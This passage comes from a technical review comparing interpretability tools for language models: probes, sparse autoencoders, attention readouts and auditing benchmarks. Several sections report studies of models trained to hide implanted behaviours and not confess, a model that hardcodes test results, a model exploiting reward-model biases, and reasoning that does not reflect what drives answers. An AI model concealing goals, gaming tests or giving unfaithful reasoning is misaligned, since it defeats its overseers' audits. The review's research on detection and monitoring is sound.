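x′ = x − (x · w) w

Removing the component of x = (3, 4) along the probe's direction w = (1, 0) leaves (0, 4), and the probe now reads zero. In a replacement test, researchers insert the property's value from another text, as in a cache transplant. Like a transplant, a removal test needs a control, such as removing a random direction. An unchanged output doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the property, because other directions may still carry it.

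Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, asked whether the features that a probe reads are the ones that drive the answer. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to respond deceptively, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". Their linear probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They then compared the probe with the model:

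1. A sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features describes the activation at the last token in layer 20.
2. One ranking orders the features by how closely their directions align with the probe's.
3. The other orders them by gradient, which estimates how much a small change in each feature would shift the difference between the logits for "True" and "False".
4. The researchers remove a group of features and let the model continue. They record how often the answer changes and how far the probe's output moves.

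The two rankings shared only 22 of their top 200 features, though about 2 would be expected by chance. The table gives averages over five runs, each removing 16 features.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Chosen by a learned mask | 17.6% | 0.40 |
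| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe moved the probe's output three times as far as removing the shared features did, but changed half as many of the model's answers. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the changes weren't due to broken output.

The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Ranking features by the probe's weights alone failed, because a feature can align well with the probe but rarely be active. Removing the probe's whole direction still changed 18.1% of answers, so the direction does affect what the model outputs. The learned mask also started from the probe, but it accounted for how active each feature was and found the most influential group.

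The difference between the groups may also be smaller than it looks. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half the data and tested on the other half, removing shared features changed 12.2% of answers and removing features high only in the probe's ranking changed 8.5%. Counting changed answers also favours features whose removal pushes the model away from its more common answer. In one test on 800 statements, the model originally answered "True" 710 times. Removing the shared features changed 86 of these answers to "False" and only 4 answers from "False" to "True". A group whose removal pushed towards "True" would have had few answers to change. The average shift in the logits would be a fairer measure.

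The study covers one model, one layer and one autoencoder, and it shows what changes a True/False answer rather than what makes a model deceive. It is still good evidence that the features a probe weights most heavily aren't necessarily causal. The same caution applies to the tokens an attention probe weights most heavily.

### Does the explanation predict behaviour on new inputs?

A removal test can show that a head matters on certain prompts even if the researcher's description of the head is wrong. To test the description, the researcher has to derive predictions from it and check them on texts that weren't used to write it. Many descriptions are too vague to test this way. The table shows how one might make a description of an induction head testable, using invented thresholds.

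| Part of the description | Vague version | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Where it attends from | repeated words | any token that also occurred in the previous 1,000 tokens |
| Where it attends to | related earlier text | the token after the latest earlier occurrence, with a weight of at least 0.5 |
| What it does otherwise | not stated | gives at least 0.8 of its weight to the first token |
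| What it passes on | information about repetition | raises the logit of the token it attends to |
| What an edit should change | not stated | replacing the earlier occurrence lowers the weight below 0.1 |

The range matters because a head can stop following its apparent rule partway through it, as the head for years in HeadVis did after 1986. The "otherwise" row also matters, because a description that fits every strong example may fit many texts where the head is inactive.

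*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar format for the behaviour of whole models. Each claim states a behaviour, how often it occurs, an edit to the prompt, and a prediction that the edit will change the frequency by at least 30 percentage points. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was given a short program in which `randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, and in 26 of 30 responses it said that the highest was 9. When the researchers renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30, so the original names had apparently caused the error.

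An automated investigator produced thousands of such experiments from naturally occurring behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a claim, and asked how likely the claim was to be true. In some runs it could also use one of three tools that read activations:

- a sparse autoencoder
- an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations
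- a natural language autoencoder, which describes an activation in ordinary text

On 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, none of the tools helped. Compared with reading the transcript alone, they changed the AUROC by −0.012 to +0.004, depending on the tool and its settings, and every confidence interval included zero.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly included a causal link only 0.6% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues consider one possible explanation, that activations are inherently incomplete for this purpose and a tool needs access to weights or circuits. QK attribution provides some of that access, but they didn't test it or any other method that reads attention.

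In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested prediction on models whose true rules they knew. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions from ten named fields, using a hidden rule that depends on one to four of them. Some copies were trained to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and the rest were not trained to explain it. An AI agent saw ten of a copy's decisions, sometimes with one tool's output, and had to predict the others.

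Asking the model for its reasons worked at least as well as any tool when it explained itself truthfully. When the explanation was false or absent, gradient-based methods improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Their scores mostly reflected which fields and values were in the input, rather than which fields decided the answer.

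### Does the tool help an investigator?

An auditing benchmark measures usefulness more directly. Researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, give an investigator some tools, and see whether the investigator finds it. The tools are useful if this investigator does better than one who can only talk to the model.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 behaviours between them, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They implanted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the models not to confess. The investigator, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right, which is a lenient standard.

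The agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool had an auxiliary model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, which raised the success rate to 58.0% without looking inside the model. Tools that read or changed activations helped on some of the easier models, averaging 46.9% success compared with 40.2% for conversation alone. On models trained more strongly against confessing, these tools made the agent slightly worse on average.

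A tool can also find relevant evidence that the agent fails to use. For a model that cheats by hardcoding the expected results of programming tests, a sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Because of it, a low score can reflect the agent's limits as well as the tool's.

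Anthropic's natural language autoencoders did better in a different audit. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together, both starting as copies of the model they want to inspect. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a text z. The reconstructor sees only z and tries to recover h. Training minimises

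‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstruction. If the text leaves out something important about the activation, the reconstruction should suffer. The texts stay readable largely because both models first practise on summaries written by Claude. After training, the reconstructions account for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

The explanations often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one included a source the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme, and claims that recur at several tokens, are more reliable. Editing an explanation can also change what the model does. When the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and related words in an explanation, then added the resulting difference to the model's activation, Claude Opus 4.6 changed the end of its rhyme about half the time.

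The audited model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that exploits supposed biases in the reward models used to train AI systems, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. It had learned about these biases from synthetic documents describing an invented academic paper. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting such biases. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could do this even without access to the training data, and the autoencoder also raised their success rate when they had all of the data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in either case. When the agents could search only the pretraining data, they found the documents quickly and the natural language autoencoder gave no benefit.

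These results come from a single model and depended on the layer read. Explanations from an autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The verbalizer also began as a copy of the audited model, so it had already learned about the invented paper and may have supplied some of that knowledge itself instead of reading it from the activation. This is not a problem in an audit, where any route to the hidden behaviour is useful, but it makes the explanations weaker evidence of what a particular activation contains.

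The success in this audit is compatible with the lack of benefit in Karvonen and colleagues' tests. A planted behaviour often shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, such as reward models in a discussion of recipes. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, and the difficulty is identifying which part is responsible. Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the natural language autoencoders, re-examined four cases where the tool had suggested a cause. Given only a description of the behaviour, older Claude models named that cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

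No attention-based tool appears to have a published score on an auditing benchmark. The tools in *AuditBench* that use the model's internals are sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared their method with sparse autoencoders and searches of the training data. The main comparison in *Pando* includes circuit tracing, but its graphs take attention weights as given. A fair test of QK attribution or an attention probe would give one investigator the tool and another only the conversation, with the same budget for each.

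## How attention-based readouts compare with linear probes and sparse autoencoders

Auditing benchmarks have not yet covered attention-based tools, but several studies compare attention probes with linear probes and SAE probes as classifiers. The results can mislead because the probes often differ both in how much text they use (a single token or the whole text) and in their inputs (raw activations or SAE features). A probe that uses more of the text may score higher for that reason alone.

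### SAE probes on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They worked mainly with layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B. Every probe read only the last token of the text.

Each SAE probe was a logistic regression fitted to the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes in the training data. If features correspond to concepts, such a probe should need fewer examples to find the relevant features and should be less easily misled by noise. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression after principal component analysis, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and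 a small neural network.

Someone who tries many SAE probes and reports the best test score will sometimes beat other methods by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues asked what SAE probes add to the set of methods a researcher already has. They call this the "quiver of arrows" approach.

1. Fit all the existing methods and score them on validation data.
2. Pick the one with the best validation score and record its score on test data.
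3. Do the same again with the SAE probes included.
4. Subtract the old test score from the new one.

Adding another method to the ones a researcher chooses from can lower test performance. Suppose logistic regression has an AUROC of 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on test data, while an SAE probe has 0.91 and 0.87. A researcher who picks the method with the higher validation score would choose the SAE probe, and test AUROC would be 0.02 lower than with logistic regression.

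With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in four ways.

| Condition | What they varied | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Existing methods with and without SAE probes |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | Existing methods with and without SAE probes |
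| Wrong labels | Up to half the training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression |
| Shifted text | Eight datasets altered, for instance by translation | One SAE probe against logistic regression |

The comparison differs in the last two rows because validation data with wrong labels, or from a different kind of text, is a poor basis for choosing a method. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any condition, and they often did worse on shifted text.

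The approach may be slightly unfair to SAE probes. With very few examples, several methods often had perfect validation scores, and the procedure broke ties in favour of an SAE probe whether or not it was better. But the best baseline also beat the best SAE probe when the two were compared directly.

In one of the failures, a feature for the phrase "living room" separated English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but the AUROC fell to 0.64 after the sentences were translated into French. The feature matched its description but was inactive on the French words. A probe built on it has the same limit, which readers could not infer from a label such as "mentions of living rooms".

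Kantamneni and colleagues also reported a partial success for SAEs. They found that many labels in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences are doubtful, since the majority verdict of three large language models differed from 25% of them. They trained several classifiers on the original labels and scored them against the majority verdicts. The classifiers were about equally accurate overall, but on the disputed sentences, one based on a single SAE feature did considerably better than logistic regression on raw activations, perhaps because a classifier with only one feature has little capacity to fit wrong labels.

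### What pooling adds

Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that probes on SAE features did slightly better than probes on raw activations. Their SAE probe used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. The baseline used the highest value of each raw coordinate, which works badly. An SAE feature is usually zero, so its maximum shows whether anything in the text activated it. A raw coordinate mixes many properties and is nearly always nonzero, so its maximum over 500 tokens may come from a token unrelated to the label.

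Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the test on 60 of their datasets with a better baseline, an attention probe with one query and one value vector. The table shows how often SAE probes beat the baselines.

| SAE probe reads | Baselines read | SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Either, chosen on validation data | Last token or attention-weighted tokens, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

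The SAE probe's win rate rose ninefold when it alone could read the whole text, but more than half of that gain disappeared when the baselines could read it too. Much of the apparent benefit of SAEs in this setting therefore came from reading more tokens.

The counts behind these percentages are small, though. None of the three percentages corresponds to a whole number of datasets out of 60, but all three fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so some datasets seem to be missing. If so, the main result is a fall from nine wins to four. The result also doesn't directly compare attention probes with SAE probes, because the winning baseline on some datasets may have been a last-token probe.

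### Asking a question before probing

Tillman and Mossing (2025) got better results for SAEs in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. The two OpenAI researchers probed a version of GPT-4o on four tasks. Two were detecting harassment and detecting violence in 2,610 expert-labelled passages. The other two were telling whether GPT-4o had answered a difficult factual question correctly and whether a film review was positive.

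Tillman and Mossing also tested prompted probing, in which the researcher adds a question after the text and probes the last token of the combined text. Suppose the text is "Bob punches Joe". An ordinary last-token probe reads the activation at "Joe", which need not encode that the text is violent. If the researcher adds "Does the passage contain violence?", the heads at the added tokens can form queries that depend on the question, attend back to "punches" and copy information from it. Tillman and Mossing suggest that this is why prompted probing works, though they didn't examine the heads. An attention probe gathers information with one query learned from labelled examples, whereas prompted probing uses the model's own heads, over many layers, to gather information in response to a question in plain English.

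The mask prevents a question at the end from changing the passage's activations, so one run over the passage is enough for any number of questions, and each question adds only a few tokens. Stating the task before the passage as well gave slightly better scores, but it requires the model to process the whole passage again for every category.

Prompted probes needed the least training data. With plenty of data, SAE probes that took each feature's maximum over the text did about as well as prompted probes. In a short summary of the work, Tillman and Mossing say SAE probes beat probes on raw activations in most of their tasks.

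The exception was film reviews, where the pooled SAE probe did worse than an ordinary last-token probe when training data was scarce. An SAE probe that read only the last token did better than the pooled one, which suggests that the last token's activations already contained the review's overall sentiment and that the other tokens mostly added noise.

Asking GPT-4o the question and comparing the logits of "Yes" and "No" was a strong baseline that required no training. Given enough examples, all the probes could beat it, most clearly at spotting wrong answers to factual questions. Combining two methods barely improved on the better one alone, whether by adding the question to an SAE probe or by feeding the model's own yes-or-no answer to a prompted probe.

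### Why the two studies differ

The most likely reason is the baseline. Tillman and Mossing compared SAE features from the whole text with raw activations from the last token, and this comparison raised the SAE win rate to 19.6% on Gemma. They pooled raw activations only by taking the mean of normalised activations or the maximum of each coordinate, and both did worse than reading the last token. They didn't train an attention probe. Their result shows that a pooled SAE probe beats a last-token probe on these tasks, but the advantage may not come from the SAE.

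The texts differ too. The moderation passages tend to be hundreds of tokens long, and a threat can occur anywhere in them. Many of the 113 datasets contain headlines, names or single sentences. In texts this short, the last token's representation can easily include information from everything before it, so pooling adds little.

Tillman and Mossing may also have used a better SAE. It had about half a million features and was trained on 136 billion tokens, then on another 7.7 billion from conversations. But Kantamneni and colleagues tried SAEs with up to a million features and found that the number of features mattered little. Training an attention probe on the same GPT-4o activations would show how much the SAE contributes, but only OpenAI can do that.

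A pooled SAE probe has one advantage over an attention probe because it takes each feature's value from the token that activates it most. It can therefore combine an insult near the start with a name near the end, each at full strength. A single attention head has only one set of token weights, which must sum to one, so it can't give both tokens full weight.

Both studies found that SAE probes tend to transfer poorly. Tillman and Mossing trained probes on English passages and tested them on other languages, and made a similar split between single messages and conversations. In two of the four cases, SAE probes did worse on the new data than last-token probes that had scored equally well on familiar data. Prompted probes matched or beat last-token probes in all four.

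Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, reports the opposite for one practical task, detecting personal information for the Japanese company Rakuten. It found that SAE probes did best when trained on synthetic text and used on real text, with wrong labels, and on text in other languages. This is the company's own account, but it is consistent with the results on Gemma, where SAE probes did better on some datasets and worse on average.

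### The gap in Reasoning Theater

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger difference between attention probes and linear probes. It examines how early a reasoning model settles on its answer. DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam. The probes' task was to predict, at each point in R1's written reasoning, which of the four options it would eventually choose, whether or not that option was correct.

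The attention probes were trained on prefixes of random length so that they would work at any stage of the reasoning. The scores below are for the best layer, averaged over all positions in each of 528 new questions.

| Probe | Input at each position | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | All tokens so far | 87.98% |
| Linear probe | The current token | 31.85% |
| Attention probe trained on random labels | All tokens so far | 28.24% |

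The first two rows differ by 56 points, but the probes had very different inputs. The attention probe could use the question, the options and all the reasoning up to that point, while the linear probe had only one token, which might be a comma or a digit in the middle of a calculation. The linear probe's failure shows that R1 doesn't keep its expected answer readable in the same way at every token. It doesn't show that a learned query is needed to find the answer, because a probe that averages the activations over all the tokens so far might also find it. Boppana and colleagues don't report such a probe, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from pooling and how much comes from learned weights.

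Boppana and colleagues also didn't tune the linear probe separately. They trained it with the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and number of epochs they had chosen for the attention probe. These settings can greatly affect the result. The attention probe scored 87.98% with a learning rate of 0.001, at most 79.48% with 0.0001, and about 25.5% with 0.00001, which is no better than guessing. In the Gemini work, a linear probe with reused settings likewise did much worse than a logistic regression on the same data. Better settings might raise the linear probe's 31.85% somewhat, but a classifier can't recover an answer from tokens that don't contain it.

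Boppana and colleagues included the random-label control to check that the attention probe wasn't learning to answer the questions itself. The control adds less than it seems to because, as with control tasks for whole texts, no probe can predict arbitrary labels for questions it has never seen, so 28.24% is just chance level. The probe's simplicity is a better argument, since taking a weighted average and applying a linear readout leaves little room for working out the answer to an exam question.

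Two other results suggest that a single token can be enough if it is the right one. Boppana and colleagues also cut R1's reasoning short and made it answer at once. On MMLU, this method also recovered R1's eventual answer early, and when it disagreed with the attention probe near the start, it was right more often. The forced answer comes from the activation at one token, where R1's own heads have gathered the relevant information, much as they do in prompted probing. A linear probe on that token would be a much fairer baseline and would probably score far above 32%.

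*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports the other result, from a test on competition mathematics. A probe on the last token before the boxed answer predicted whether Qwen3-8B's answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.894, although the probe was trained on problems from an easier collection. The best predictor based on the model's token probabilities reached 0.752.

The weak baseline doesn't undermine Boppana and colleagues' main use of their probe, which depends only on the probe's accuracy. On MMLU questions, the probe could often predict R1's answer before the reasoning began, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the written reasoning, could not do so until much later. The researchers call such reasoning performative. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of harder science questions, the probe's accuracy and Gemini's rose together. Part of the gap on MMLU may come from Gemini's instructions to answer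 "N/A" unless the text showed a clear preference.

Boppana and colleagues also used the probe to stop R1 early. Stopping once the probe was 95% confident kept 97% of R1's accuracy on MMLU and used 68% fewer tokens. Without further training, the same kind of probe predicted R1's choices on GPQA-Diamond with 67.77% accuracy, and fine-tuning on a few questions from that set raised this by only 0.01 points. The probes were less reliable on smaller models. On a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, the probes for most layers failed to predict the answer, which Boppana and colleagues suspect was due to unstable training.

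### Very few positive examples

Linear probes that also pool are needed to separate the effect of pooling from that of a learned query. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) included such probes in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They tested an attention probe and 12 others, which combine three types (linear, SAE and cosine similarity) with four ways of pooling (mean, maximum, last token and softmax). The cosine probe measures whether a text's pooled activation is closer in direction to the average positive example or to the average negative one.

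Someone who monitors a model for rare misbehaviour may have thousands of harmless examples and only a few bad ones. They could train on all the harmless examples or discard most of them to balance the classes. Tyagi and Heimersheim compared these options for spam emails on Gemma-2-9B and for dishonest answers on Llama-3.3-70B, using 1 to 10 positive examples. The unbalanced training sets had 1,750 negative examples for spam and 340 for dishonesty.

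Keeping all the negative examples was better on average, raising the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. The benefit almost vanished with 50 to 150 positive examples. When probes trained on email classified text messages, AUROC rose by only 0.012, and the share of spam caught at a 1% false alarm rate fell by about 3 percentage points.

Attention probes did not follow the general pattern. On spam, they had lower AUROC when trained on the unbalanced data, but they often caught a large share of the spam at the 1% false alarm rate when trained on balanced data. Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that the many negative examples in the unbalanced data overwhelm attention probes.

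Differences in training may also explain the attention probe's poor result on spam. The loss for linear and SAE probes gave the rare class extra weight, but no such weighting is reported for attention probes. With 5 positive and 1,750 negative examples, a probe that gives every text the same very low probability of being spam already has an average loss of only about 0.02. The attention probe's training stopped early when improvements fell below 0.005. If that limit applied to the average loss, training could easily have ended before the probe learned to find the spam. The result is therefore only weak evidence that learned queries cope badly with rare positives, though it is a good reason to use a weighted loss.

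They also had a language model write extra spam. Doubling the number of positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. With ten or twenty times as many, most kinds of probe stopped improving or got worse, but SAE probes kept improving. Spam is an easy concept for a modern model, so five examples may not be enough to detect an unfamiliar kind of deception.

### Equal tuning on reasoning traces

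In *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared linear, attention and SAE probes on nine tasks about reasoning traces, such as predicting whether Qwen3-32B will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. To avoid the problem of borrowed settings, they searched 50 configurations for each type of probe, and included the pooling rule in the linear probe's search. They also tested GPT-5.2 and a simple word-frequency classifier on the text of the traces.

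For most of the tasks, the score is the share of positive examples a method gets right multiplied by the share of negative ones, so guessing scores 0.25. No method was always best. On data unlike the training data, the attention probe and the word-frequency classifier had median scores clearly above chance. The word-frequency classifier uses only the text, not activations, so it also serves as a baseline for the probes.

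All three types of probe predicted the end of the reasoning with an AUROC above 0.90 on the unfamiliar data, so the choice between them made little difference. GPT-5.2 did worse than chance because it predicted that Qwen would stop almost every time. The test had only 58 examples, but they were hard because each came from a point where Qwen was about to state an answer and could then either stop or keep checking it.

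### Ranking and calibration in forecasting models

The probes in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (July 2026) predict whether a model's forecast of a news event will turn out to be right. They read Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained for forecasting. The study compares three ways of pooling over tokens, in all 36 layers: the mean, a single trained query, and a covariance probe, which computes

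(1/N) (XL)ᵀ(XR)

The rows of X are the activations of the N tokens, and L and R are trained matrices that project each activation onto a few directions. The result measures how strongly pairs of directions occur together at the same tokens, and a linear classifier takes it as input.

Suppose two texts have two tokens each, and a probe measures each token along two directions. The tokens' values are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in the first text, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) in the second. Both directions average zero in both texts, so a mean probe can't tell the texts apart. A covariance probe can, because the product of the two values averages 1 in the first text and −1 in the second.

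Attention probes ranked right forecasts above wrong ones about as well as covariance probes did, but they were persistently overconfident. AUROC doesn't measure overconfidence because it depends only on the order of the scores. The study therefore also reports expected calibration error, which groups forecasts by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. If forecasts with 80% confidence are right 60% of the time, that group contributes a gap of 0.20. The chosen covariance probe had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the probabilities the model wrote down, though both had an AUROC of about 0.76.

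The study repeated the test on two models with no special training for forecasting.

| Model | Reported probe | AUROC, probe | AUROC, model's stated confidence | Calibration error, probe | Calibration error, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Mean | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Attention | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

On GLM-4.7-Flash, a covariance probe had the highest AUROC, 0.790. On GLM-4.5-Air, a linear probe had the lowest calibration error, 0.097. The differences between pooling methods are small compared with the gap between the probes and the model's stated confidence, and even smaller compared with the 56-point gap in *Reasoning Theater*. Learned weights seem to add little on this task when every probe covers much of the text.

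Attention probes are not inherently overconfident. Boppana and colleagues found theirs well calibrated on R1, though probes for another model, GPT-OSS, became overconfident when moved from MMLU to GPQA-Diamond. Rescaling the scores using a validation set can often correct overconfidence without changing their ranking.

The same study used an attention probe to check whether the model's written reasoning reflects what drives its forecasts. The researchers removed one news article at a time from the prompt. This clearly changed the forecast in 460 cases, but in 107 of them (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it would between two runs of the same prompt. In 78.5% of those 107 cases, the probe's output moved in the same direction as the forecast. Across all the experiments, which also included adding false articles, changes in the probe's output had a rank correlation of 0.565 with changes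 in the forecast. The correlation for changes in the written reasoning was 0.215, but that figure covers only the removals.

This result is useful because the probe detects effects that someone reading the reasoning would miss. But nobody tried a mean or last-token probe in the same role, so the result may be due more to the activations than to the attention probe.

### Six methods side by side

The methods in the table serve different purposes, so a single ranking would make little sense. A probe may have the highest AUROC and still not help explain why a head attended to a word.

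| Method | Reads | Labels needed | Cost | Output | Tests causal use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activation at one token, or a fixed pooling of several | Labelled texts | Very low | A score for the property | No |
| Attention probe | Activations at all tokens | Labelled texts | Very low to run, but training is sensitive to settings | A score, and a weight for each token | No |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activation at each token | None for the dictionary, labelled texts for an SAE probe | High to train, low to run | A list of active features | Only if researchers edit the features |
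| Attention-map reading | The model's own attention weights | None for viewing, labelled texts for a detector | Grows with the square of the text if stored in full | Where each head attended | No |
| QK attribution | Activations at a query and a key token, with the head's weights | None beyond training the SAEs | High, with an SAE for every layer and much sorting by hand | Feature pairs behind one attention score | Only with follow-up edits |
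| Cache transplant | Cached keys and values from two texts | None, but carefully matched texts | One run per text and one per transplant | How the answer changes | Yes |

Researchers appear to have scored both methods on the same task for only four of the 15 possible pairs of methods in the table. Three are the pairs among linear, attention and SAE probes. The fourth is attention maps and linear classifiers on hidden states, which the Lookback Lens and AttnDA experiments compared.

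Nobody seems to have compared a detector based on attention maps with an attention probe or an SAE probe. Testing an attention probe on the injected instructions from the AttnDA tests would show whether attention maps still transfer better than a baseline that uses the whole input.

No study has scored QK attribution and cache transplants against each other or against any of the other four methods. Some researchers combine methods on a single example. Kamath and colleagues build their attributions from SAE features, and Brauer and colleagues looked at attention weights before transplanting filler states. In both cases one method supplied or guided the other, so the results don't show which would have found more by itself.

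The addition task that Wu and Shomali used would suit such a comparison, because their transplants already traced the stored value to one token and a few layers. A researcher could train an attention probe to predict the answer and check whether it attends mostly to that token. They could also apply QK attribution to the heads that read the token and check whether the leading feature pairs involve the variable's name, position or value. The transplants measured separately how often the answer followed each of these, so the two sets of results could be compared.
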